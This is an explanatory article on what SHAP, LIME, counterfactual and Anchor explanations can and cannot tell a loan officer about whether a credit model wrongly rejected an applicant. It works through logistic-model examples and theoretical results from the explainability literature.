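# What loan officers can and cannot learn from feature-level explanations of credit rejections

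## How a credit model rejects an applicant and how the score is split among features

Credit scoring is the practice of estimating from data how likely a person or firm is to repay a loan. Lenders do this with a credit model, a statistical or machine-learning model that takes in facts about an applicant and returns a probability of default, its estimate of the chance that the applicant will not repay. The lender rejects the applicant if this probability, the score, is above a cutoff. At many lenders, a loan officer looks at the model's recommendation before it takes effect and often sees a feature attribution beside the score. The attribution lists the applicant's features, which are the model's inputs, such as income or the number of late payments, and gives a number for how far each one moved the applicant's score up or down.

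An officer who sees such a list next to a rejection must judge whether the applicant would repay and whether there is good enough reason for an override, a decision that departs from the model's recommendation. How much the list can help depends on what its numbers measure and on what the lender later learns about the applicants it rejects.

### From application to decision

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), of the US bank Wells Fargo, describe the usual set-up in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. For each past customer, the lender has the features at the time of application and a 1 or a 0 for whether the customer defaulted within some period, such as a year. The lender uses these records to fit a function p(x) that turns features into a probability of default. It then computes this probability for each new applicant, and the recommendation is approval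 if the probability is at or below a cutoff and rejection if it is above. Nair and colleagues add that the real process is usually more complex, and that a person guided by the model's result may make the decision.

The traditional model is logistic regression. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, so 50% becomes 0, 20% about −1.39 and 10% about −2.2. The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum back into a probability. Anyone with the coefficients can see how much a late payment changes the log-odds. Newer models are harder to interpret. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that the European Central Bank (ECB) held with 13 of the banks it supervises. For credit scoring, these banks mainly use models built from decision trees. A model with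 hundreds of trees has no coefficient for late payments. Attribution methods are meant for such models, but they also work on a logistic model, where one can check the arithmetic by hand.

The cutoff depends on how much the lender earns from repaid loans and loses on defaults. A default usually costs the lender much more than a repaid loan earns. If it costs four times as much, a group of 100 borrowers with 20 defaults earns 80 units and loses 80, so the lender breaks even at a default rate of 20%. Above that rate, lending to the group loses money even if most borrowers repay.

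How much a loan officer gets to decide varies. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), which summarises self-reports from 13 banks, credit models support human decisions except for small retail loans, which banks often automate. The banks also mean different things by a "human in the loop". In some cases, the human only explains the decision to customers who ask. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so small a sample, but it is enough to show that officers cannot always reverse a rejection.

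Some of these banks work with outside firms to break a model's output down into the contributions of single features. The banks mostly described explanation tools as a way to monitor the model, though, and it remains unclear how many officers see such a breakdown for individual cases. The argument for showing it to them predates the ECB's workshops. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) imagined a doctor who sees which symptoms counted for and against a diagnosis of flu. They argued that people can use their knowledge of a field to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasoning behind it. In *Explaining Explainability*, Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to credit, saying that an explanation can help staff assess whether the reasons for a score are plausible and so decide when to overrule it.

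*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), published with an IBM group's toolkit of explanation methods, treats the loan officer and the rejected applicant as separate users. To help the officer check whether a recommendation is justified, it proposes showing similar people from the lender's data. It gives the explanation by features to the applicant, who wants to know what to change. Nair and colleagues likewise designed their attribution to supply the reasons that US law entitles a rejected applicant to receive. An officer who reads a list of features made for applicants is using it for a different purpose.

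### Good applicants and the outcomes nobody sees

A good applicant is one who would repay the loan if the lender made it. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses "good" and "bad" for those who repay and those who default. A wrongful rejection is the rejection of a good applicant, even if the lender handled the data it had correctly. A rejection can also go wrong when the applicant's data do not warrant it, as when a credit bureau has recorded a late payment that never happened. Such a rejection is a mistake whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

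Lenders cannot count their wrongful rejections from ordinary records because they see who repays only among the people they lent to. This problem is called selective labels (the "label" is the outcome, repaid or defaulted), and it affects testing a model as much as building it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the problem this way: the data for judging a new decision system come from the same system that people hope to improve.

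A lender can lack repayment outcomes for most of its applications. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the public files of LendingClub, a US online lender, for 2012. Of 390,644 applications, 53,367 led to loans, and 8,644 of those loans defaulted, about one in six. The other 337,277 applications, 86% of the total, have no repayment outcome. The recorded features are also not quite comparable between accepted and rejected applicants. The loan amount for an accepted applicant may already include a reduction by the credit department, while the amount for a rejected applicant is the sum requested.

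A lender can learn how the applicants it would normally reject would repay by approving some applicants at random, but this is expensive and therefore rare. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, did it, and Kozodoi and colleagues had the results. They counted borrowers as bad if they fell at least three months behind on payments. Of 39,579 accepted applicants, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of the 1,967 approved at random. The rate for the 18,047 rejected applicants is unknown, and it can't be calculated from the other two. Even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the rate for accepted and rejected applicants together would be only 58%, which is still below the 66% in the random sample. The random sample must therefore differ from the rest in some further way, perhaps in when people applied. The figures do show that accepted borrowers are a poor guide to how all applicants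 would repay, but they can't show how many good applicants Monedo rejected.

Kozodoi and colleagues used artificial data, in which every applicant's outcome is known, to measure how misleading it is to test a credit model only on past accepted applicants. That test suggested that about 1.4% of the people the model would approve were bad risks, compared with about 21% when the model was tested on a sample of all applicants.

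Statisticians have tried to fill this gap without lending to rejected applicants. One approach, reject inference, assigns estimated outcomes to rejected applicants and trains the model on those as well. Kozodoi and colleagues, who propose a version of it, conclude that it has modest potential to improve a model. Another approach is to look for a "shadow variable", something that predicts repayment but had no influence of its own on who got a loan. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger data set, and found no usable shadow variable in either. He explains that a lender that selects people for their expected repayment will use any characteristic that predicts it, which disqualifies that characteristic as a shadow variable.

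Officers add to the difficulty when they override the model because of something that is not among its features, such as the court judgments over debt that Kozodoi and colleagues mention. Accepted and rejected applicants with identical features are then no longer alike, and no adjustment based on those features can correct for the difference. Officers also get lopsided feedback, because they eventually learn when an applicant they approved defaults, but not when one they rejected would have repaid.

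### One applicant, four contributions

Take a lender with a logistic model of four features and a cutoff of 20%. Over its past applicants the model's log-odds average −2.2, which corresponds to a probability of default of 10%. (The average of the probabilities themselves would be somewhat higher, because the conversion from log-odds is not a straight line.) A new applicant comes out at −0.6, or 35%, and the recommendation is rejection. The applicant's record, and the way the model arrives at the result, look like this:

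| Feature | This applicant | Average | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 per payment | +0.9 |
| Card utilisation (share of the card limit in use) | 75% | 40% | 2.0 per 100 points | +0.7 |
| Length of credit history | 2 years | 8 years | −0.05 per year | +0.3 |
| Annual income | 46,000 | 40,000 | −0.05 per 1,000 | −0.3 |

An officer would normally see the first and last columns, perhaps as red and green bars. A plus sign means more risk. The four contributions add up to +1.6, and adding that to −2.2 gives −0.6.

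The late payment contributes +0.9, which is the coefficient times the difference between this applicant's one late payment and the average of 0.1, or 1.0 × (1 − 0.1). The late payment's full effect on the score is 1.0, but the contribution is smaller because it is measured from the average applicant rather than from zero late payments. Income's contribution is negative because this applicant earns a little more than average, and higher income lowers the estimated risk.

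Some lenders show a score on which higher is better, which reverses the signs, so a positive contribution helps the applicant. Bauer and colleagues give an example in which the average score is 650 and an applicant called Alice scores 720. The 70-point difference is the sum of six contributions. High income adds 30 points, a low debt-to-income ratio 20, no late payments 25 and a long credit history 10, while a newly opened account subtracts 10 and heavy card use 5.

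### SHAP: averaging over orders

If the features of a logistic model are independent, multiplying each feature's coefficient by its distance from the average is enough to split the score. SHAP extends this rule to any model. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) took the idea from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides the difference between the applicant's score and the average score among them.

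Begin with none of the applicant's features known. The best guess at the score is then the average. Now reveal the features one at a time, and note after each how far the expected score moves. After the last one the guess has arrived at the applicant's actual score, so the moves add up to the whole difference. The size of a single move may depend on which features came before it. SHAP therefore repeats the exercise for every possible order and gives each feature the average of its moves. In symbols, with n features, the contribution of feature i is

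φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score one would expect knowing only the features in S, and |S| is the number of features in that set. The second bracket is the move that feature i causes when it arrives after S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With four features there are 24 orders. The late payment comes first in a quarter of them, and it comes second, straight after card utilisation, in a twelfth.

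The late payment adds 0.9 in log-odds regardless of the order in which features are revealed, so averaging over the orders doesn't change its contribution. On the probability scale, the order matters. The late payment raises the applicant's probability from 10% to 21% if it is revealed first, and from 18% to 35% if it is revealed last. Averaged over all 24 orders, with the average applicant as the starting point, it accounts for about 14 of the 25 percentage points between 10% and 35%. An officer could therefore see either "+0.9" or "+14 points" for the same applicant and the same model.

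Even in log-odds, the order in which features are changed affects how much of the score each one receives if the features interact. Suppose the model adds extra risk for people who both pay late and run their cards near the limit, beyond what each feature adds alone. For the two-feature case, Nair and colleagues calculate the change from the late payment once with utilisation at the applicant's level and once with it at the comparison level, then average the two results. This method divides the extra risk between the two features.

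Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of splitting a score has three properties together: the contributions add up to the score, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature counts for at least as much in every combination. Somebody still has to choose v, which defines what it means for a feature to be unknown. Sarpong and Commey (2026) put this choice at the centre of their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. One can fill in the unknown value from other applicants' records regardless of what else is known about this applicant, or use only values that go with the known features, so that a late payer's unknown utilisation is likely to be high. The two methods agree when the features are independent, but features in credit data seldom are, so one model can yield two different lists of contributions for the same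 applicant.

Choosing v involves choosing a reference, the applicant or group with which an attribution compares the rejected applicant. Standard SHAP uses the average over a set of records, often the model's training data. Nair and colleagues think a rejected applicant should instead be compared with someone who would be approved. They mention a common practice of using values at or near the best possible, suggest the median as arguably more reasonable, and also consider the approved profile closest to the applicant's own. If the reference were an approved applicant who never paid late, the late payment in the example would contribute 1.0 × (1 − 0) = +1.0 instead of +0.9. The probability of default would still be 35%.

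### LIME: a straight line near the applicant

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, starts from a different picture. A complicated model may bend and jump across the whole range of applicants and still be roughly straight in the neighbourhood of one of them. So LIME makes up a large number of artificial applicants by varying the real one, runs each through the credit model, gives more weight to those that resemble the real applicant, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of that linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

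Σ π(z) ( f(z) − g(z′) )² + Ω(g)

over the artificial applicants z. Here f(z) is the credit model's output, z′ is a simplified description of z, π(z) is larger the closer z lies to the real applicant, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g short enough to read.

The explanation depends a good deal on how the software generates its artificial applicants. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed the default version for tabular data, the kind lenders have, in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. This version divides each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles. To create an artificial applicant, it picks a bin for each feature at random, with equal probability, and draws a value from inside it. The simplified description records only whether each feature fell into the same bin as the real applicant's. Closeness then depends on how many bins match, so an artificial applicant just across a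 bin boundary counts as no nearer than one at the far end of the range.

This determines what LIME compares the applicant with. Garreau and von Luxburg show that, for a linear model, LIME's weights are proportional to the coefficients, and a feature the model does not use gets zero, apart from sampling noise. Given enough samples, the weight is the coefficient times the gap between the average of the applicant's bin and the average of the other bins. Suppose card utilisation averages 10%, 25%, 45% and 80% in the four quartiles. The applicant, at 75%, falls in the top quartile, and the other three average about 27%, so LIME's weight in log-odds is 2.0 × (0.80 − 0.27), about +1.07, where SHAP had +0.7. (LIME usually explains the probability rather than the log-odds, which would change the figure again.) Both numbers are correct, because SHAP compares this applicant with the average applicant,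 while LIME compares the top quarter of card users with everyone else. An applicant using 100% of the limit would therefore get the same +1.07 from LIME.

LIME's weights also need not add up to the applicant's score, as Lundberg and Lee point out, so an officer cannot check them by summing. Nair and colleagues have a more basic doubt about using a local fit to explain rejections. If the nearest applicant whom the lender would approve is far from the rejected one, a straight line that fits well near the rejected applicant may fit badly near the approved one.

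### What happens if a feature changes

Back to the four SHAP contributions, +0.9, +0.7, +0.3 and −0.3. The applicant stands at −0.6 and the cutoff at −1.39, so an approval needs a drop of about 0.79. Some changes get there:

| Record | Log-odds | Probability of default | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | −0.6 | 35% | Reject |
| Late payment corrected to zero | −1.6 | 17% | Approve |
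| Utilisation at the average (40%) | −1.3 | 21% | Reject |
| Utilisation at 35% | −1.4 | 19.8% | Approve |

Suppose the officer calls the credit bureau and learns that the late payment belongs to somebody else. Correcting the record removes the full 1.0 from the score, the probability of default falls to 17%, and the model now recommends approval. The late-payment line on the new screen reads −0.1, because having no late payments is slightly better than the average of 0.1. The attribution helped by putting the late payment at the top of the list of things to check. But the officer could not have detected the error from the +0.9, because a genuine late payment would have produced the same figure. The corrected record warrants approval, but if the model's probability is right, 17 in 100 applicants with such a record would still default.

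Moving utilisation to the average removes its whole contribution of 0.7 but leaves the applicant at 21%, just on the wrong side of the cutoff. Moving it five points further, to 35%, brings an approval. The statement "with utilisation at 35% the decision would have been different" is a counterfactual explanation, which names a small change in the features that would have altered the decision. An officer cannot work this out from the contribution alone, because the contribution is measured from the average and does not show where the cutoff is. The explanation also describes a record the applicant does not have, so it is not a reason to approve today's loan.

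### The 65

Now suppose that the late payment is genuine, every entry is correct, and the model is calibrated for this record, meaning that about 35 of every 100 applicants who share it would default. The cutoff rejects all 100, including the 65 or so who would not default. A lender would struggle to confirm the calibration because it normally approves nobody at 35%, so it has outcomes at that level only from overrides or from random approvals such as Monedo's.

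The rule makes financial sense. At the four-to-one cost assumed earlier, lending to the whole group would earn 65 units and lose 140. But 65 of these 100 rejections are wrongful, and an officer who could pick out the good applicants would help both them and the lender.

All 100 applicants have one late payment, cards at 75% of the limit, two years of credit history and an income of 46,000. They therefore have the same probability of default and the same explanation, with contributions of +0.9, +0.7, +0.3 and −0.3. With LIME, these figures may vary slightly between runs because the method draws random samples, but the variation is unrelated to who repays. Whatever separates the 65 from the 35 lies outside the four features. Some of it has not happened yet, such as a layoff next spring. Some may be discoverable on the day of the application through what lenders call soft information, which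 is what an officer learns that is not among the model's features, such as a signed contract for a better job or a plausible account of the late payment. The four numbers on the officer's screen don't help to tell whether a particular applicant is one of the 65.

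## What theory says an explanation can reveal about a wrong rejection

The limit on the four contributions applies to any explanation computed from an applicant's features and the model's prediction. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that such an explanation has no value to an ideal decision maker, and they describe how an imperfect decision maker might still benefit.

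### An ideal officer learns nothing from the list

Guo and colleagues treat an explanation as one more piece of information for a decision. Every decision involves a state that nobody can observe yet (whether the applicant will repay), a choice of actions (approve or reject) and a payoff for each combination. The ideal decision maker knows how often applicants with any given information repay, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. On average this earns

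R(V) = E[ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

Here V is the information and u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in state s. The inner average is over the possible states given V, and the outer average is over all applicants. The value of a new piece of information is the amount by which it raises R.

Now let X be the features, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z the explanation. Proposition 1 is

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

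Once X and Ŷ are known, only one explanation is possible, whether the applicant goes on to repay or to default, so seeing it can't change the odds between the two. Information economists call Z a "garbling" of X and Ŷ, meaning that anyone who has those two could produce Z without knowing anything more about the state. By the same argument, the prediction itself adds nothing for an ideal decision maker who already sees all of the model's inputs.

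Approving the applicant at 35% loses money on average, and the four contributions on the screen don't change the 35%. No officer who has only the record, the score and the list can expect to do better than an ideal decision maker with the same information, who would reject all 100.

The theory assumes that the officer sees the features. If the screen shows only the score and the list, the officer can learn something from the list about the record behind the score. Guo and colleagues measured how much explanations convey on their own when the task is to detect heart disease from chest X-rays. An ideal decision maker would learn less from LIME and SHAP than from similar past cases, and far less from any of these than from the X-rays themselves.

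The theorem also requires that the explanation depend only on the features and the prediction, so it doesn't cover an explanation that drew on a fresh file from the credit bureau. LIME's random sampling technically violates this condition, but the violation makes no practical difference. The theorem still applies when the officer has soft information, because X can include things that only the officer knows. An ideal officer who had interviewed the applicant would therefore have no more use for the feature contributions than one who had not.

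### Why a real officer may still gain

The theorem requires an officer to know the default rate for every possible record, which no officer does. Guo and colleagues describe people who work from a blurred version of the features, such as an officer who skims a file with forty entries and misses the late payment. An explanation that lists the late payment first shows this officer information that was already in the file. Other people have the right beliefs but sometimes choose the wrong action. They might compare the highlighted features with their own understanding of credit risk to judge when to trust the model.

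Someone who doesn't know how the features relate to repayment gains nothing in either way. They can't judge whether a contribution of +0.9 for a late payment is sensible, so they would need something more direct, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

Proposition 1 is therefore compatible with field experiments in which explanations helped loan evaluators, but it implies that any such gain comes from better use of information the officer already had. Guo and colleagues suggest working out in advance how much room there is for this gain, and they did so for two earlier experiments with text. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and their unaided judgments captured only about a fifth of the value that the text offered. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting words at random raised it by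 7, and the margins of error overlap. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations held almost nothing that people's own judgments had missed, and accuracy changed by at most two points in either direction.

The random highlights show that people can do better with an explanation on the screen even if its content has nothing to do with how the model works, so an improvement in such experiments may not come from the explanation's content.

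### Ways for a rejection to be wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) precisely defines two mistakes: rejecting a good applicant and rejecting someone whose data do not warrant rejection.

They call a decision normatively correct if it matches the fact the lender cares about. A normatively incorrect rejection is thus a wrongful rejection. A decision is epistemically correct if it is the one that the applicant's true features warrant. Write q(x) for the true share of defaulters among people with features x, and c for the cutoff. The two decisions to compare are

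warranted decision: reject if q(x) > c

actual decision: reject if q̂(x̃) > c

where q̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the record as the lender has it. The two can differ because the model estimates badly or because the record contains an error. The 65 rejections in the earlier example are normatively incorrect and epistemically correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker kinds of error, which concern the applicant's neighbourhood, meaning all records within some small distance of the applicant's own. This gives four levels at which someone could contest a rejection, with the strongest grounds at the top:

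| Level | What is wrong | Explanation methods that can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The applicant would have repaid | None of those examined |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true features warrant approval | None of those examined |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes an unwarranted decision for some record in the neighbourhood | Counterfactual explanations, Anchors |
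| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability of default is off for some record in the neighbourhood | LIME |

If the lender has recorded the features correctly, an error at the epistemic level implies an error at each level below it. The reverse does not hold, and an officer who finds an error somewhere in the neighbourhood is still far from having a reason to approve this applicant.

### When an explanation clashes with common sense

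The usual argument for explanations is that an officer can compare them with what any lender knows. Freiesleben and colleagues found explanations that contradicted this knowledge when they used the German Credit data, a public set of 1,000 loan cases. They fitted a decision tree with no depth limit and searched for the rejected applicant closest to approval. This person had asked for 1,344 and would have got the loan by asking for 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight, so a larger request looked safer.

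An officer would rightly find this absurd. The tree was a bad model, since it was right 68% of the time on data where approving everyone would be right 70% of the time. But the absurdity is much less useful than it looks for deciding about one applicant.

Theorem 1 concerns counterfactual explanations. Suppose the officer is right that two nearly identical applications deserve the same decision. The model rejected the applicant's and approved the other, so either the rejection or the approval was wrong.

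A made-up lender, adapted from the paper's counterexample, shows how the mistake can lie with the other application. The only feature is a savings score between 0 and 1, the cutoff is a 50% probability of default, and the neighbourhood covers scores within 0.1 of the applicant's. True risk falls steadily as savings rise, but the model's estimate falls too quickly up to a score of 0.5 and then rises.

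| Savings score | True probability of default | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Warranted decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80% | 60% | Reject | Reject |
| 0.26 | 74% | 48% | Approve | Reject |
| 0.60 | 40% | 20% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.74 | 26% | 48% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 20% | 60% | Reject | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 learns that a score of 0.26 would have brought an approval. This small difference shouldn't change the decision, because both applications warrant rejection. An officer who approves the applicant for consistency repeats the mistake the model makes at 0.26. The applicant at 0.80 gets a similar explanation, that a score of 0.74 would have brought an approval, but here the rejection is the mistake. The officer may notice that the model rejects this applicant but would approve one with less savings. That is a good reason to distrust the model, but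 it doesn't show which of the two decisions is wrong.

The officer's premise that similar applicants should get the same decision can also fail. Freiesleben and colleagues mention two applicants aged 17 and 18, only one of whom can legally sign a loan contract. More commonly, similar applicants fall on either side of a cutoff. A lender that rejects anyone with an estimated default risk above 20% will treat applicants at 19.9% and 20.1% differently, and both decisions are warranted if the estimates are good. A very small change is also most likely to flip the decision for applicants near the cutoff.

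Theorem 2 covers LIME and has more conditions. Suppose that higher savings truly lower the risk, but LIME's straight line shows risk rising with savings. Suppose also that all of LIME's artificial applicants lie in the neighbourhood and that their features vary independently. If the mean squared error of the line's fit to the model is smaller than the variance of the line's savings term, the model's estimate must be wrong for some record nearby. In an accurate model, estimated risk would fall as savings rise, and no falling curve can fit a rising line better than a flat one does. A flat one leaves an error equal to that variance, so a smaller error rules out an accurate model.

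However, a model's estimates can be wrong without causing any wrong decisions. At a savings score of 0.60, the model's estimate is 20% instead of 40% and rises with savings, but everyone with a score between 0.5 and 0.7 warrants approval and gets it. Similarly, if the cutoff is 20% and a model estimates 45% for an applicant whose true figure is 40%, the applicant would still be rejected after the model was corrected.

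Theorem 3 concerns Anchors, a method from the inventors of LIME. An Anchor is a rule that nearly always leads to the same decision in the applicant's neighbourhood, such as "reject if the loan is longer than 31.5 months and the checking-account status is low". An officer may hold a contrary rule, such as that good savings are enough to justify approving a long loan. If the officer's rule is correct, and the share of the neighbourhood that satisfies both rules is larger than the share of exceptions the Anchor allows, the model must have wrongly rejected some of the records that satisfy both.

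A stronger claim than the theorem's would fail for an applicant whom the officer's rule doesn't cover. If the rule does cover the applicant and really is sufficient for approval, the rejection is unwarranted, which is more than the theorem claims. But the officer can then conclude this from the rule and the rejection alone, without the Anchor. Few lending rules are that reliable anyway. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a very high salary, which heavy debts or an unstable job history can outweigh.

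They don't prove a theorem about SHAP, but they expect a version that uses counterfactual references to do even worse. This version relies on the model's predictions for records far from the applicant, so it can't reliably detect even an inaccuracy near the applicant.

Even if a clash with sound intuitions doesn't prove a rejection wrong, rejections that clash with them may still be wrong more often than others. Only repayment data could settle that. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this kind of clash very weak evidence of a wrong rejection because most models make errors somewhere, but they don't measure how weak it is. They would instead base a reversal on disagreement among equally good models, incorrect feature values, or further evidence about the applicant.

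### Checking a recommendation when the answer lies in the future

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that helpful explanations all let people check whether a recommendation is correct. For example, if a system reports only that there is a way through a maze, a person has to solve the maze to be sure. If the system also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds and catch a mistake. The explanation works even if it has little to do with how the system found the path.

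Fok and Weld then sort 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation helped people check the answer. They look for complementary performance, meaning that the person and the system together do better than either does alone. All five tasks where the explanation allowed a check, including the maze and several kinds of question answering, showed it. Of the other 24, which included a lending task, 21 did not. The remaining three did, but people performed as well with only the recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld formed the theory while looking at these results and judged for themselves which explanations allow a check, so the pattern is more a summary of the evidence than a test of the theory.

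Lists of feature contributions mostly fall among the 24. Fok and Weld think these lists can occasionally expose a glaring fault, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But a wrong recommendation usually comes with a plausible explanation. A late payment and a nearly exhausted card limit look like good reasons for rejection, even for an applicant who would repay. Officers also sometimes dismiss a correct recommendation because its explanation looks strange.

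In lending, no format of explanation would let an officer verify a recommendation on the day of the decision, because whether an applicant repays depends partly on later events. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two loan applications that have identical features and get the same recommendation, but one borrower defaults and the other repays. Grading the officer by outcomes would mean calling the same decision appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Fok and Weld instead propose asking whether the officer relied on whichever party, human or machine, was more likely to be right. By that standard, an officer who knows only the record and accepts all 100 rejections has done nothing wrong, although 65 of them are wrongful.

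An officer can still check whether the inputs are correct, as in the earlier call to the credit bureau, but this doesn't show whether the applicant would repay the loan.

Guo and colleagues reject the idea that explanations have to be verifiable to be useful. Being told that a model is generally unreliable doesn't help an officer verify anything about a particular applicant, but it may lead the officer to give more weight to an interview. They are right about this, but the two papers also use different standards of usefulness. Guo and colleagues count an explanation as useful if people do better with it than without it, while Fok and Weld also require them to do better than the model. In the hotel-review experiment, which appears in both papers, highlighting improved people's accuracy but didn't raise it above the model's. Fok and Weld's stricter standard is the relevant one for an officer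 who wants to find good applicants among those the model rejects, because the officer has to outperform the model on exactly those cases.

### What a contribution shows about the model itself

In the logistic example, the officer can use the list to learn how the model behaves. Card utilisation contributes +0.7, and the officer can correctly infer that lower utilisation would lower the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that this kind of inference fails for richer models.

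The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if the features' contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. It is linear if each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's own function whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature.

The problem arises because a feature's contribution is measured against the model's average prediction. Suppose a model uses only card utilisation, and an applicant at 75% utilisation has a 35% probability of default. If the average probability is 25%, completeness requires the contribution to equal the difference, +10 percentage points. In one such model, the probability rises from 30% to 40% as utilisation goes from 70% to 80%. In another, it falls from 40% to 30%. Both give 35% at 75% utilisation, and both can average 25%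 given suitable values elsewhere. The officer sees +10 points in both cases, but paying the card down to 70% would lower the applicant's probability of default under the first model and raise it under the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this construction. They can build a model with any chosen behaviour near the applicant and any chosen contribution for the feature, so no rule for reading the contributions can reliably tell two kinds of behaviour apart. If an officer has to say whether the score rises or falls with a feature, the success rates on rising models and on falling models can't add up to more than 100%, which the officer could also reach by tossing a coin or always answering "rises".

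These success rates are for the worst case across every model in the class, so the theorem doesn't rule out SHAP doing better than guessing on the particular model a lender uses. The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, with part of the reference group outside that range, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models. Tree models, which the banks in the European Central Bank's workshops mostly use for credit scoring, have predictions that change in steps, so they don't meet the richness condition as stated.

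Bilodeau and colleagues also examined whether worst cases are rare in practice. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they prove that the sign of the contribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained small neural networks on five public tabular data sets, including one on credit approvals, and tested how well explanations predict whether a modest increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. SHAP was close to guessing in almost all of their experiments. On the tabular data, LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better, which makes sense because the question is local.

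The paper's alternative is to test the model directly. To see what happens at a utilisation of 35%, an officer can enter 35% and look at the score. The number of evaluations can become large when many features may change together. In one of the paper's examples, a check on ten features takes about 20,000 evaluations to detect a dependence with over 90% probability. Testing one feature for one applicant is easy, if the lender lets officers do it.

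*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an informative explanation by what it adds to the reader's prior knowledge. The reader starts with all the models the lender might be using that give this applicant the observed score, then keeps only those that would also produce the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can fit labels assigned by coin tosses. A set that can fit any random labels leaves open almost every possibility about other applicants.

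This is a more demanding test than whether the explanation rules anything out. Suppose the model could be any smooth function, and the explanation is the gradient, the slope of the model at the applicant's position. Learning the slope excludes every function with a different slope there. But for each excluded function, there is another that has the right slope and differs from it only in a tiny region around the applicant, so the reader has learned nothing about how the model treats anyone else.

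Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is likewise uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree, but becomes informative if the tree is shallow. Counterfactual explanations are uninformative for smooth functions in general but become informative if there is a known limit on how fast the score can change. The shallow-tree result covers a single tree, so a lender whose model adds up hundreds of trees can't assume it applies.

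The practical advice is for lenders to disclose more than the list. They could tell officers how simple or stable the model is, or guarantee that an explanation holds for a whole region around the applicant. Even then, officers would learn only about the model, because the proof doesn't use any information about repayment.

### Season, a feature that matters and predicts nothing

Simple models escape both of these results, but correlated features cause a different problem for them. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem using suppressor variables. A suppressor carries no information about the outcome by itself, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature.

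Suppose a bank lends to people whose overdrafts swell in winter and shrink in summer, regardless of how reliable they are. Let x₁ be the overdraft and x₂ an index of the season, both measured from their averages, so that

x₁ = risk + season

x₂ = season

Risk and season are independent, so the season alone is useless for predicting default. The best model is nevertheless x₁ − x₂, because the subtraction leaves exactly the risk. (Haufe and colleagues use the same example with the sign of x₂ reversed.) Two applicants with the same risk then get these contributions from the standard version of SHAP:

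| | Risk | Season | Overdraft x₁ | Score x₁ − x₂ | Contribution of overdraft | Contribution of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | +3 | −2 |
| Summer applicant | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Both applicants are equally risky. An average overdraft is a bad sign in a month when overdrafts are usually low, and the model correctly accounts for this. But the list attributes all of the summer applicant's excess risk to the season, so an officer could easily conclude that the bank is rejecting someone for applying in July and mistakenly override the model.

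A version of SHAP that accounts for the correlation between features reduces the effect but does not remove it. If risk and season are normally distributed with equal variance, the season's contribution becomes −0.25 for the winter applicant and +0.5 for the summer applicant. Haufe and colleagues report that LIME and counterfactual explanations also give weight to suppressors.

The common checks on an explanation don't help here. Deleting the season from the data makes the model's predictions worse, which seems to confirm that the season is important. Changing x₂ on the screen while leaving x₁ alone moves the score, but no real applicant can change in that way, because a different season would bring a different overdraft and the two changes would cancel out. Publishing the coefficients, which are 1 and −1, doesn't help either, because the officer still wouldn't know how the features are related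 in the data.

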